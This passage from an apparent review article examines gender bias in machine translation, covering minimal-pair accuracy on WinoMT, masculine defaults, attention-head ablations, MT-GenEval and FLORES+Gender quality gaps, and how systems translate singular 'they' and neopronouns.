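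| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 58.6% | 36.7% |

Even mBART, the best of them, failed on at least one sentence in more than 60% of the pairs. The language models, although much larger, did no better than the older translation models.

Most of the successful pairs were about jobs associated with women, which made up 82% of OPUS-MT's successes, 69% of NLLB-200's and 62% of mBART's. Translating "he" correctly for a librarian is easy because the프로그램 defaults to the masculine form, but translating "she" correctly for a mechanic requires a feminine form that the program rarely uses. None of the three models produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. That word is a difficult case because it is also the ordinary Italian name for the science of mechanics, but the same pattern appears across the whole set of jobs.

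### How much the measure adds

Minimal Pair Accuracy ranks the six systems in the same order as overall gender accuracy. Neither paper examines how much information the metric adds, but their published figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose that getting a sentence right with "she" made a program neither more nor less likely to get it right with "he". The two successes would then be independent, and the share of pairs with both right would be the product of the two accuracies. The accuracies differ a lot between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men, so the multiplication has to be done within each group. The groups are the same size, so the expected score is the average of the two products:

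expected = ½ × (she_W × he_W + she_M × he_M)

Here she_W is the accuracy for women in jobs associated with women, he_M is the accuracy for men in jobs associated with men, and so on. For OPUS-MT this gives:

½ × (0.341 × 0.591 + 0.092 × 0.773) = 0.136

OPUS-MT should therefore have scored 13.6%, but it scored 6.1%. The same figures also show how often a program got only one sentence of a pair right and how often it got neither right.

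| System | Expected if independent | Actual | Only one right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 13.6% | 6.1% | 78% | 16% |
| NLLB-200 | 32.6% | 30.2% | 62% | 8% |
| mBART | 38.5% | 38.5% | 54% | 8% |
| Llama 2 | 18.3% | 13.1% | 79% | 8% |
| TowerBase | 17.3% | 12.3% | 77% | 11% |
| TowerInstruct | 36.8% | 36.7% | 52% | 11% |

A system falls below the expected score when it tends to keep the same gender in both translations, because being right with one pronoun then means being wrong with the other. A system that ignored the pronoun completely would get exactly one sentence right in every pair. OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase come fairly close to this, getting only one sentence right in nearly four out of five pairs. Minimal Pair Accuracy reveals this tendency, which can't be seen in the ordinary accuracies.

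Counting only the pairs translated correctly both ways adds very little information about mBART and TowerInstruct, because the accuracies for each pronoun and group of jobs predict their scores almost exactly. The measure is still easier to interpret than ordinary accuracy, since a program that never changes the gender scores 0 instead of about 50%.

mBART's perfect match is partly a coincidence. It got about 48% of the pairs right for jobs associated with women, where independence predicts 44%, and about 29% for jobs associated with men, where independence predicts 33%. The two differences cancel out. Scoring problems can also hide a tendency to keep the same gender. If the scoring program can't detect the gender of a particular Italian noun, both sentences in the pair fail together, which makes the successes look more closely linked than they are.

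The last column helps rule out general instability. A program that changed genders at random would translate "she" as a man and "he" as a woman as often as it got both right. mBART got both sentences right in 38% of pairs and neither right in only 8%, and some of that 8% must be translations whose gender the scoring program couldn't detect. Random changes therefore can't explain most of mBART's successes, though they could explain OPUS-MT's, since it got neither sentence right more than twice as often as it got both right.

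### Replacing the pronoun with "they"

A low pair score shows that a program often ignores the pronoun, but not which gender it prefers without one. To measure this, Manna and colleagues made a neutral version of WinoMT. They replaced the gendered pronouns with "they" or "them" and adjusted the verbs, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." ("They" has other uses that complicate its translation, but here it serves only to remove the cue.)

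They call the resulting split between masculine and feminine translations the Prior Bias. The masculine share is:

masculine share = masculine translations / (masculine + feminine translations)

Among translations with a detectable gender, the masculine share was 85.3% for Llama 2, 85.6% for TowerBase and 75.2% for TowerInstruct. Roughly half of the sentences are about jobs associated with women, so a program that followed stereotypes would produce a masculine share near 50%. All three models must therefore have translated many nurses, housekeepers or other people in such jobs as masculine.

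How strongly a system defaults to the masculine doesn't show how closely its translations follow the actual gender makeup of each job. Murillo and colleagues compared the gender used in Spanish translations from Basque with labor statistics for each occupation. Both models favored the masculine overall, but the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 (1 would be a perfect correlation).

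### What instruction tuning changed

TowerBase translates better than Llama 2 in general, but its extra training didn't help with gender. Instruction tuning, which turned TowerBase into TowerInstruct, tripled Minimal Pair Accuracy and raised accuracy for women from 22.6% to 52.0%. The correctly translated pairs also became evenly divided between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

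Accuracy for men fell from 78.4% to 72.9%. Most of this loss seems to be among men in jobs associated with women, for whom accuracy fell from 64.7% to 58.4%. For men in jobs associated with men, it fell from 88.5% to 86.5%. Manna and colleagues describe the change as a redistribution, because the model had become more likely to produce feminine forms, including where they were wrong.

Calling this "redistribution" understates the improvement. The share of correct translations rose by 29 percentage points for women and fell by less than six for men. If the model had only become more likely to write feminine forms, it would have added about as many wrong ones after "he" as right ones after "she". Part of the loss for men may not involve wrong genders, since the share of translations with no detectable gender rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

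These results suggested that instruction tuning makes a model use the pronoun more and also weakens its masculine default. Newer models show that one can happen without the other. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested TowerPlus and GemmaX2, two 9-billion-parameter translation models built on Google's Gemma 2, and extended the test to Spanish, French and German. The last column gives the masculine share for sentences with "they", as a range across the four languages.

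| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 81–87% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.5% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 10.4% | 23.9% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 72.2% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 87.0% | 70.5% | 79.9% | 89–93% |

TowerPlus was the best at following the pronoun in every language, and it also had the strongest masculine default. It used the masculine nearly every time the English gave no cue to gender, but usually switched to the feminine when the English used "she". A human translator who followed the generic masculine convention would do much the same. TowerPlus's high masculine share is therefore a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes, although readers may still object to a translation in which every person of unspecified gender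 is a man.

Scores of this kind can also become outdated quickly. In Italian, Gemma 2 scored 10.2% and TowerPlus scored 64.3%. The models are the same size, so the difference comes from training.

All three models tuned for translation did worst in Italian and second worst in French. This could be partly a scoring problem, because the article "l'" in both languages hides the gender of nouns such as "analista" and "artiste". Small differences between scores deserve little weight, since TowerInstruct scored 33.3% in Italian here but 36.7% in the same group's previous study.

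### Attention to "she" and "he"

Manna and colleagues also looked inside the models to see how information about the pronoun reaches the word for the profession. All the models are Transformers, which represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, several components called attention heads mix in information from other words. A head gives every word it can use a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head gives "she" a large weight while the model is processing "librarian", much of the information the head passes on comes from "she".

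In the three older translation models, the researchers measured attention in the part that reads the English. The Italian noun comes before any Italian pronoun, so the model has to connect "librarian" with "she" from the English alone. The sentences average about 13 words, so evenly divided attention would give each word a weight of about 0.08. Attention heads that put much more weight than this on the pronoun probably have a special role.

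OPUS-MT had one head like this, in an early layer, while NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two in later layers. In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few heads attended strongly to "she", while a larger number attended more weakly to "he". NLLB-200 seemed to have different heads for the two pronouns. Manna and colleagues connect the stronger response to "she" with the masculine default. A model that writes masculine forms by default has little need to respond to "he", but must respond to "she" to produce any other form.

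The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They looked only at pairs that the models translated correctly, and most of those were about jobs associated with women. Usually, then, only "she" fitted the stereotype, so some of the difference in attention may come from the stereotype instead of the pronoun.

In the language models, the researchers measured how much attention the English pronoun received as the model wrote the Italian word for the profession. One head in layer 15 gave "she" a weight of 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct.

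A head might give large weights to any pronoun, regardless of whom it refers to. To check this, Manna and colleagues measured the attention to the pronoun while the models were writing the word for the other person in the sentence (the nurse, in "The doctor asked the nurse to help her"). The same head gave the pronoun a weight of only 0.01 to 0.04, so it attended to the pronoun mainly when the pronoun mattered for the word being written.

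This evidence is only correlational. An attention head can give "she" a large weight without affecting the final choice of gender, and information about "she" can also reach the noun indirectly, through other words. TowerBase, for example, attended clearly more to "she" than Llama 2 did, yet translated slightly fewer pairs correctly. Comparing attention in successful and failed pairs would have helped, but the analysis left out the failures.

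### Switching off attention heads

The study of TowerPlus and GemmaX2 provides stronger evidence, because Manna and colleagues changed the models and observed the effect. They ranked the attention heads by how much weight each gave to the pronoun, then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. They did this only for pairs the model had translated correctly, and measured how likely the model was to begin the noun phrase with a masculine article such as "il" or a feminine one such as "la".

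Switching off 4 of TowerInstruct's 1,024 heads changed its preference from "la" to a masculine article in 74% of the Italian sentences about women. In sentences about men, it changed to the feminine in only 10%. GemmaX2's preference changed less often. With 12 of its 672 heads off, it changed to the masculine in 50% of the sentences about women and to the feminine in 8% of those about men. For TowerPlus, with 7 of 672 heads off, the figures were 27% and 0.6%. The results in Spanish and French were similar.

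As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The probabilities hardly changed, even with 20 heads off. The effect therefore comes from the heads that attend to the pronoun, not from general damage to the model.

Without those four heads, TowerInstruct switched to the masculine in 74% of the sentences about women, close to the 76% of people it translates as masculine in Italian when the English has "they". Losing the heads therefore seems to affect these sentences almost as much as deleting the pronoun would. TowerPlus switched in only 27% of them, although it translates 89% of people as masculine when there is no cue, so most of its information about "she" must reach the article in some other way. This fits its much better pair scores, since a model with several routes for the same information should make fewer mistakes.

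The small effect on men doesn't prove that the models don't use "he". If a model stops using "he" and defaults to the masculine, the translation is still correct. Manna and colleagues also note that masculine cues might work through other parts of the model.

Stereotypes also had an effect, especially in GemmaX2. With the heads off, the pronoun influenced its translations less and the job influenced them more. It switched to the masculine for 70% of women in jobs associated with men, but for only 31% of women in jobs associated with women. In TowerPlus, the two rates were almost the same.

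Developers might reduce gender errors by retraining only these few heads, which would take much less work than balancing the enormous amount of text used to train a model. The researchers suggest this but haven't tried it.

### Limits of the pair tests

The first two studies cover only translation from English into Italian. The third adds languages that are closely related to Italian or mark gender similarly, as German does. The largest models tested have 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have.

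The automatic scoring is another weakness. Across all of WinoMT, it found no gender in 9.4% of Llama 2's translations, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's, and counted these as errors. Manna and colleagues found that their overall conclusions would hold even if all these translations were correct. But the scoring can affect Minimal Pair Accuracy more than ordinary accuracy, because one translation without a detectable gender fails the whole pair.

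The scoring can also give credit for a bad translation. Manna and colleagues give "il governante" as the expected form for a male housekeeper, but it means "the ruler".

### Chatbots and commercial services

Nobody seems to have published Minimal Pair Accuracy for the leading models of 2026. The papers by Manna and colleagues contain only single examples from ChatGPT. In September 2025, it translated the female farmer as the masculine "il contadino" and repeated its March 2025 mistake with the male housekeeper.

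Their newest example, from July 26, 2026, uses the sentence about the cook's soup, once with "he helped" and once with "she helped". ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" both times, so the pair fails. The pronoun still changed another part of the translation. For "she helped", ChatGPT wrote "perché lei aveva aiutato", using the Italian word for "she", but for "he helped" it wrote "perché aveva aiutato", with no pronoun. It may have treated "he" as the cook, who is masculine in both translations, or it may have left out a masculine pronoun that would clash with "la governante". One pair isn't enough to tell which, especially with a noun as awkward as "governante".

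The closest thing to a larger test of well-known services is Xu and Mendes's (2026) *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*. They had four systems translate 120 anti-stereotypical WinoMT sentences into European Portuguese and checked the results by hand, which avoids the problems of automatic scoring. Google Translate gave the person the right gender in 67.5% of the sentences, DeepL in 58.3%, ChatGPT-4o in 55.0% and DeepSeek-V3 in 51.7%.

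Xu and Mendes couldn't calculate Minimal Pair Accuracy because they didn't translate the matching pro-stereotypical sentences. But a pair counts as correct only if its anti-stereotypical sentence is translated correctly, so ChatGPT-4o could have scored at most 55% on the pairs containing the sentences they tested. This is lower than TowerPlus's score in any of its four languages, although the comparison is rough because the languages and scoring methods differ. Both chatbot models are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably do better.

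DeepSeek-V3 had the most lopsided results. It translated 75% of the people as masculine when exactly half should have been, yet the pronoun's gender was clear and correct in 96.7% of its translations. That compares with 54.2% for Google Translate, which more often left the pronoun out or used a form that doesn't show gender.

Xu and Mendes take this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3 is good at preserving gender cues. That seems too generous, because a program can translate "she" as "ela" without working out who "she" is. In the English sentence "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", "she" is meant to be the mechanic. If a translation has a male mechanic, a female clerk and the pronoun "ela", a Portuguese reader will conclude that the clerk won the lottery.

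## Masculine and feminine versions of the same real sentences

WinoMT checks only the gender of one noun, so it can't show whether a translation also gets worse in other ways when it is about a woman. Sun and colleagues used FairMT and found hints of such a decline in Google Translate, but they compared quality only in the few pairs that had failed their test. Other researchers have scored complete sets of translations, mostly of sentences from real text.

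### Pairs made from Wikipedia sentences

For *MT-GenEval* (2022), Currey, Nădejde and colleagues at Amazon collected English Wikipedia sentences that make someone's gender clear. They left out sentences that mention both men and women, and sentences with first names, because a name can itself affect a translation. Annotators then rewrote each sentence for the other gender, which gave a test set of 300 pairs.

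Professional translators wrote references in Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They translated the original sentence from scratch and then edited that translation to fit the rewritten sentence. The two references should therefore differ only in words that depend on gender.

One sentence describes a woman whose family moved to the Midwest, where "she was educated and permanently scarred by dour nuns". The masculine version changes the nuns to monks as well as "she" to "he", so the pair differs in more than pronouns. The French reference translations end with "elle a été éduquée et irrémédiablement traumatisée par des religieuses austères" and "il a été éduqué et irrémédiablement traumatisé par des moines austères".

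To score gender, a program lists the words that appear only in the reference for the other gender:

W = O \ R

Here R is the set of words in the correct reference and O is the set of words in the other reference. A translation fails if it contains any word in W. For the sentence about the woman, W consists of "il", "éduqué", "traumatisé" and "moines", so "elle a été éduqué" fails. As with Minimal Pair Accuracy, a pair counts as correct only if both translations pass.

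This rule misses mistakes in words that neither reference contains. A system could write "elle a été scolarisé", with a masculine ending on a different verb, and pass. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, point out that even an empty translation passes, and the untranslated English passes at least 90% of the time. They also required a translation to contain at least one word with the correct gender, which lowered the average score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, from 72.8% to 59.2%.

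The model's accuracy is probably higher than 59.2%, because the scoring rejects some good translations. For example, it can count the "le" in "le 17 mars" (March 17) as a masculine word if the reference translation has "du 17 mars". When Merx and colleagues told the model the person's gender, the stricter score rose only to 65.2%.

In another part of MT-GenEval, the gender cue comes in an earlier sentence. Professional translators judged that three commercial systems got the gender right in 50.5% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the system and language, which is not much better than guessing. Gemma 3 27B's score on a stricter measure rose from 47.0% to 67.5% when the input included the surrounding paragraph.

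### How many BLEU points a wrong ending costs

Currey and colleagues also compared the overall quality of the translations, using BLEU:

quality gap = BLEU (sentences about men) − BLEU (sentences about women)

The table shows the range across the three commercial systems, which the paper doesn't name.

| Language | Quality gap in BLEU points |
|---|---|
| Russian | 12.9 to 15.3 |
| German | 12.3 to 13.0 |
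| Portuguese | 12.3 to 13.2 |
| Spanish | 11.0 to 11.3 |
| French | 9.2 to 11.0 |
| Italian | 9.0 to 9.2 |
| Hindi | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Arabic | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The average difference is 9.6 BLEU points, which is very large. *FairTranslate* (2025) also found that four language models translating into French got their best BLEU and COMET scores on sentences about men and their worst on gender-inclusive ones.

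However, a wrong gender lowers BLEU all by itself. Suppose a system reproduced the French reference for the woman exactly, except that it wrote "éduqué" and "traumatisé". The full sentence has 20 words, counting the period as one, and 18 of them match. BLEU also checks sequences of two, three and four words, and each wrong word spoils every sequence that includes it. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares:

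BLEU = 100 × (18/20 × 15/19 × 12/18 × 10/17)^(1/4) = 72.7

Two missing letters lower the score of an otherwise perfect translation by 27 points. Real translations match their references much less closely, so their scores have less room to fall, but a ten-point gap could still come largely from wrong genders.

Currey and colleagues had a native speaker read the German translations of 50 sentences with the largest gaps in either direction. In most of them, parts unrelated to gender also differed in quality. These differences were much larger where the masculine version was better than where the feminine version was. This is some evidence that the rest of the translation is worse too, but one person read only the extreme cases, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

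One example comes from a model that Currey and colleagues trained themselves. In translating "We had to repair our relationship because I wanted my mother back" into German, the model rendered "wanted my mother back" as "meine Mutter pflegte" ("took care of my mother"). With "father" in place of "mother", it produced "meinen Vater wollte" ("wanted my father"), which omits "back" but is closer to the English. Both translations get the parent's gender right.

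The model may associate mothers with care, or it may translate "wanted back" so unreliably that almost any new noun would change the verb. The study has no control swaps to show which.

### Translating into Basque

Murillo and colleagues built a second test, FLORES+Gender, which measures the quality of translations into Basque. Basque has no grammatical gender, so a system can't get a gendered ending wrong, and any remaining gap in quality between masculine and feminine sentences must come from something else. The team started from FLORES+, a standard collection of sentences from news, children's books and travel guides. From these, they took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences that show someone's gender, and wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each.

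They also changed names, so "Cristina" might become "Cristian", and adapted the Basque references to match. The two Basque translations should therefore be nearly the same apart from names and words like "man" and "woman".

Murillo and colleagues tested 15 systems with two scores. The first, chrF++, is a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. The second, the translation edit rate, counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. The table gives the chrF++ differences for six of the systems. A positive number means the masculine versions scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

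| System | From Spanish | From English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −1.08* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | −0.24 | −0.59 |
| Google Translate | +0.26 | +0.01 |
| NLLB-200 | −0.49 | −1.50* |
| Batua | +0.43* | −1.00 |

Batua is a commercial translation service for Basque. Its 0.43 from Spanish is significant but its −1.00 from English is not, at least partly because there are fewer than half as many English sentences.

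To test for significance, a computer randomly swaps or keeps the labels "masculine" and "feminine" in each pair, then recalculates the average difference. It does this 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the repetitions produce a difference as large as the real one, the result counts as significant.

Five of the 60 comparisons (15 systems, two source languages and two scores) were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. When translating from Spanish, Batua did better on the masculine versions by both scores, and Google Translate did so only by edit rate. When translating from English, Claude Sonnet 4 and NLLB-200 did better on the feminine versions.

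The small differences don't consistently favor one gender either. By chrF++, 11 of the 15 systems did slightly better on the masculine versions when translating from Spanish, but 13 did slightly better on the feminine versions when translating from English. These majorities are weaker evidence than they seem, because all the systems translated the same sentences, and a few unusual sentences could shift most systems' scores in the same direction.

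Some of the masculine advantage in translation from Spanish may come from the generic masculine, which appears in about 60% of the Spanish sentences. For example, "los parisinos" means Parisians in general, but "las parisinas" means only Parisian women, so changing the gender also changes the meaning. NLLB-200 and two Basque services, Itzuli and Elia, had a significantly larger masculine advantage on these sentences than on the others.

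Current systems show little sign of generally doing worse at translation into Basque when the person is a woman. The English set is so small that it could miss a real gap of half a point, but even that would be much smaller than the gaps in MT-GenEval.

### One reference or two

The Basque test follows a method from Meta. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) put 118 descriptions of people into three templates to make sentences such as "I'm an alcoholic." Professional linguists translated 325 of these sentences into 50 languages, with separate masculine and feminine versions where a language needs them. The researchers then tested NLLB-200.

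When it translated from English into 26 languages, it scored on average more than 8 spBLEU points higher against the masculine references than against the feminine ones. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words. The difference was 22.6 points in Spanish and 26.4 in Arabic.

The 8-point gap shows how strongly the system defaults to the masculine, unlike the gap in MT-GenEval, which is a difference in translation quality. Here, a single translation is compared with both references. NLLB-200 translated "I'm an alcoholic" as "Yo soy un alcohólico", which is identical to the masculine reference but matches only two of the four words in the feminine one, "Yo soy una alcohólica". The translation is good, since the English doesn't give the speaker's gender.

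Accepting either reference removes the penalty for choosing one gender. Doing so raised the average score by only 0.7 points over the masculine references alone, so NLLB-200 must have produced few translations that matched the feminine reference better. In MT-GenEval, by contrast, the English states the gender, so a translation that matches the wrong reference contains an error.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also translated the masculine and feminine versions into English. This is much closer to the Basque test, because both versions have the same English reference. The masculine versions scored 3.8 points higher on average, though for five languages the feminine ones did about as well or slightly better.

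Some of the mistakes were serious. NLLB-200 correctly translated the Spanish sentence "Tengo amigos huérfanos" as "I have friends who are orphans", but it translated the feminine version, "Tengo amigas huérfanas", as "I have friends who are widows".

The English references may account for part of the 3.8 points, however. One template is a question about what someone thinks of a certain group of "children". The feminine Spanish version has "niñas", which normally means "girls", while the masculine "niños" can mean "boys" or "children". A system that correctly writes "girls" loses points because the reference has "children". The Basque test doesn't have this problem because its references change along with the source.

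*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from a much larger test of the same kind, which generated about 6 million sentences in eight languages. Masculine sentences scored almost 4 chrF points higher than feminine ones, and scores were more than 12 points higher with masculine references than with feminine ones. The larger sample makes the averages more precise but doesn't correct a problem with the references.

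The gap for Arabic varied greatly between tests. It was the smallest in MT-GenEval and the largest in Multilingual HolisticBias, both into and out of English. The English sentences stated the gender in MT-GenEval but not in Multilingual HolisticBias, which could explain the difference for translation into Arabic but not the 24-point gap from Arabic into English. The systems and the kind of text also differed, and neither paper explains its Arabic result.

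### Real talks and invented sentences

Systems usually get gender right more often in natural text than in sentences designed to be difficult. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Test Suites Task*, tested the English-to-German systems in that year's WMT competition on 200 passages from TED talks, which make up a German version of the MuST-SHE collection. They checked whether the words that show a person's gender were masculine or feminine, ignoring any that the system had translated with a different word.

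The 11 systems, which included GPT-4, averaged 85% accuracy for women and 79% for men in passages with a gender cue, and every system did at least slightly better for women. A masculine default should have made men easier to translate correctly, so the result probably reflects the passages, which were not matched pairs, or the scoring, rather than a preference for women.

Other passages, such as "I'm a journalist", had no gender cue, so the correct answer depended on who was giving the talk. GPT-4 matched the speaker's gender 96% of the time for men and 11% for women. No system could have known the answer from the text, so this gap reflects the same masculine default. Counting both kinds of passage together would have made the systems look biased even where the English indicated the gender.

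Sant and colleagues give the clearest comparison of natural and invented text, because they ran the same systems on both. In Spanish, Google Translate's gender accuracy was 95.1% on the natural sentences in MuST-SHE, which come from TED talks, and 70.9% on the invented sentences in WinoMT. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 91.0% and 53.3%. TED speakers rarely put two professions and an ambiguous pronoun in one sentence, and they mention fewer people who go against a stereotype than WinoMT does.

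A high score on ordinary text can therefore hide a weakness that appears only in unusual cases. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024), a later test of dialogue, found that the open model Aya 23 always made Spanish adjectives agree with the person's gender when the description was pro-stereotypical. When it was anti-stereotypical, the model did so only 65.5% of the time, even though the English made the gender clear.

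### Rare errors and average scores

A few disastrous translations can also have little effect on an average. If the translation of one of the 155 English sentences in FLORES+Gender scored 50 chrF++ points lower for the feminine version, the average would fall by only about 0.3. The significance test wouldn't detect this, because half of its shuffles would swap that pair's masculine and feminine scores.

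When Llama 3.1 8B translated from English, its edit rate was 61 points worse for the masculine versions, but this difference was not significant, and the chrF++ difference was zero. A few translations that ran on far too long could explain both results.

In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) tested how an error affects the reader. They used 360 short English texts, each about one person. In one, an architect thinks that "her day was going well" and is happy to discuss "her career trajectory". If the second "her" becomes "his", the text seems to be about two people.

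Four open models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation. The researchers had first tried using language models for this count, but the answers changed with the wording of the question.

EuroLLM 22B had the highest automatic quality score in all three languages, yet readers correctly counted one person in only 77% to 81% of its translations. Gemma 3 12B scored slightly lower on quality, but readers counted correctly in 87% to 89% of its translations. When readers counted too many people, it was usually because a pronoun or the word for the person had changed gender.

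These texts are templates, and the main results don't separate "he" from "she", so the study can't show whether texts about women are affected more. Some readers may also have accepted a masculine job title for a woman, while others thought it referred to a second person. But the study shows that changing one word can alter who a text is about while barely affecting its score.

The same kind of error occurs in natural text. One of the TED sentences that Rescigno and colleagues studied is about women who had to stop working when they married because their husbands "wouldn't let them work". TowerInstruct and mBART both translated "married" with the feminine "sposate" but "them" with the masculine "li", which could make an Italian reader think the husbands were keeping men from working.

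Counting such errors by hand in matched masculine and feminine texts would be a more direct test than comparing average scores. The small German check by Currey and colleagues (2022) seems to be the closest anyone has come.

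## Replacing "he" or "she" with "they" or a new pronoun

English speakers also use "they" for one person when they don't know the person's gender or when the person is non-binary (not exclusively a man or a woman). Some people prefer newer pronouns, called neopronouns, such as "xe" or "ey". A researcher can replace "she" with any of these and compare the translations as before. But it is harder to say how the translation should change, because many languages have no established equivalent.

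### Eight pronouns in three translation services

In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) tested Google Translate, DeepL and Bing with eight pronouns: "he", "she", "they", "xe", "ey", the noun-based "vam", an emoji and the digit 0. They put each one into ten sentences from WinoMT and ten simpler ones, such as "Liam lost his phone". Together, these sentences covered forms like "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". Four extra sentences for "themself" brought the total to 164 English sentences. The services translated them into Danish, French, German, Italian and Farsi, though DeepL didn't offer Farsi.

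Native speakers judged whether each translation was grammatical and whether it kept the meaning of the English, first ignoring the pronoun and then including it. When "they" or a new pronoun replaced "he" or "she", the share of grammatical translations fell by up to 16 percentage points, depending on the pronoun. The share that kept the meaning fell by up to 13 points when the judges ignored the pronoun, and by up to 47 when they included it.

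The 13-point drop is the most relevant of these results to reliability, because it means that an unfamiliar pronoun also damaged other parts of the sentence. In Farsi, which has no grammatical gender, 79% of the translations of sentences with "he" or "she" kept the rest of the meaning, compared with only 45% for "vam". Even with the familiar "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical.

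One of the simple sentences was "Olivia found eir ring", where "eir" is the possessive of "ey". With "her", a correct German translation would be "Olivia fand ihren Ring". With "eir", one service produced "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", which copies the pronoun and makes it a type of ring, as in "diamond ring". In another sentence, Liam gets a good grade, "so vam was happy". The German translation has "Vam" with a capital letter, so a reader would probably think someone named Vam was happy about Liam's grade.

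The services copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" about 58% of the time, the emoji 68% and the digit 74%. Some people would want to keep their pronoun in every language, so copying isn't necessarily a mistake. When the services did translate "xe" or "ey", they used a masculine or feminine pronoun 56% of the time.

The translation services translated "they" about as often as "he" and "she", and usually kept it neutral when they used an existing singular pronoun. In one exception, a sentence about an attendant giving a guard flowers, "them" became "ihm" (him) in German. The error began when the service translated "guard" as "Wachmann", a male guard, so "ihm" agrees with that noun.

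### "They" as a plural

*FairTranslate*, the English-French test from 2025, looks at "they" more closely. It has 806 sentences about people at work, each in male, female and inclusive versions. The inclusive French reference translations use "iel", a recent blend of "il" (he) and "elle" (she), and nouns with both endings, such as "diététicien.ne" (dietitian).

Four open language models translated the sentences, first with a plain request and then with two added instructions. One described the model as free of gender bias and friendly to LGBTQA+ people, and the other listed inclusive French forms. The table gives BLEU scores before and after, and the number of inclusive sentences (out of 806) whose translation contained an inclusive form.

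| Model | Male | Female | Inclusive | Sentences with inclusive forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 → 44.7 | 42.3 → 42.1 | 36.7 → 37.1 | 5 → 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.4 → 39.3 | 38.9 → 36.4 | 33.8 → 32.2 | 0 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 → 45.2 | 43.7 → 42.8 | 37.5 → 38.3 | 1 → 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.9 → 55.3 | 51.4 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 45.9 | 0 → 86 |

The male versions still scored highest with the added instructions. The instructions lowered every male and female score, while the inclusive scores rose by less than a point for three models and fell for Mistral.

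The counts in the last column understate performance, because 310 of the 806 sentences give no gender cue in English and so don't call for an inclusive form. But even if all 86 of Llama 3.3's successes came from the other 496 sentences, its success rate on those would be only 17%.

The instruction about French forms also told the models to use them "only if explicitly requested", and otherwise to choose the usual masculine or feminine. The pronoun "they" may not count as an explicit request. The researchers added this restriction because the models had started making every sentence neutral, which suggests that the models could produce neutral forms more often than the table implies.

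The most common problem was that Gemma 2 translated singular "they" as a plural, usually "ils". It did this in most of the 246 sentences where the English uses "they" for one person, and in nearly half of them even with the added instructions. This probably explains why the inclusive versions did worst where the English has a clear cue nearby. In those sentences they scored 13.8 BLEU points below the male versions on average, compared with 6.0 points in sentences without a cue.

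ChatGPT had made the same mistake two years earlier. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, asked it to translate 50 sentences such as "They are a doctor" into Bengali on ten different days. ChatGPT used the plural pronoun "tara" every time. Bengali has gender-neutral singular pronouns, and "a doctor" shows that the sentence is about one person, so neither a gap in the language nor ambiguity can explain the error.

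They also swapped "he" for "she" in sentences about ten occupations, such as "He is an actor" and "She is an actor". ChatGPT chose the correct masculine or feminine noun each time, but it used the respectful pronoun "tini" for the men and the plainer "shey" for the women. Bengali grammar doesn't require that difference. Random instability is unlikely to favor men in all ten pairs, so this is good evidence of gender bias, although the sentences were nearly identical apart from the occupation.

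*FairTranslate* concludes that language models don't properly understand the singular "they" in English. This no longer seems true of the best ones. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had people and language models decide whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 Reddit comments. Kimi K3 was right 94.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91.7%, and a majority vote of 48 people 86.2%. Kimi K3 still did worse when "they" meant one specific person than when it was plural.

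However, a model can identify a sentence as neutral and still give it a gendered translation. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had five open models label English sentences from the European Parliament as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate them accordingly into Italian, Spanish, German or Greek. The labels were mostly right, but the models often produced masculine or feminine translations of sentences they had labeled neutral. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, did best overall.

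### Measuring a system's uncertainty

When the English sentence uses "they", a masculine and a feminine noun may both be acceptable in the translation, so a system has less basis for confidence in either. The neutral version of WinoMT by Manna and colleagues shows which gender a system picks in such cases. Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured its certainty about the choice.

They used WinoMT sentences in three versions, with "he", "she" and "they". For each version, they had a system generate 128 translations, choosing words at random according to the probabilities it had calculated. One of their measures, gender entropy, depends only on the gender of the translated noun. If p is the share of feminine translations and the rest are masculine, it is:

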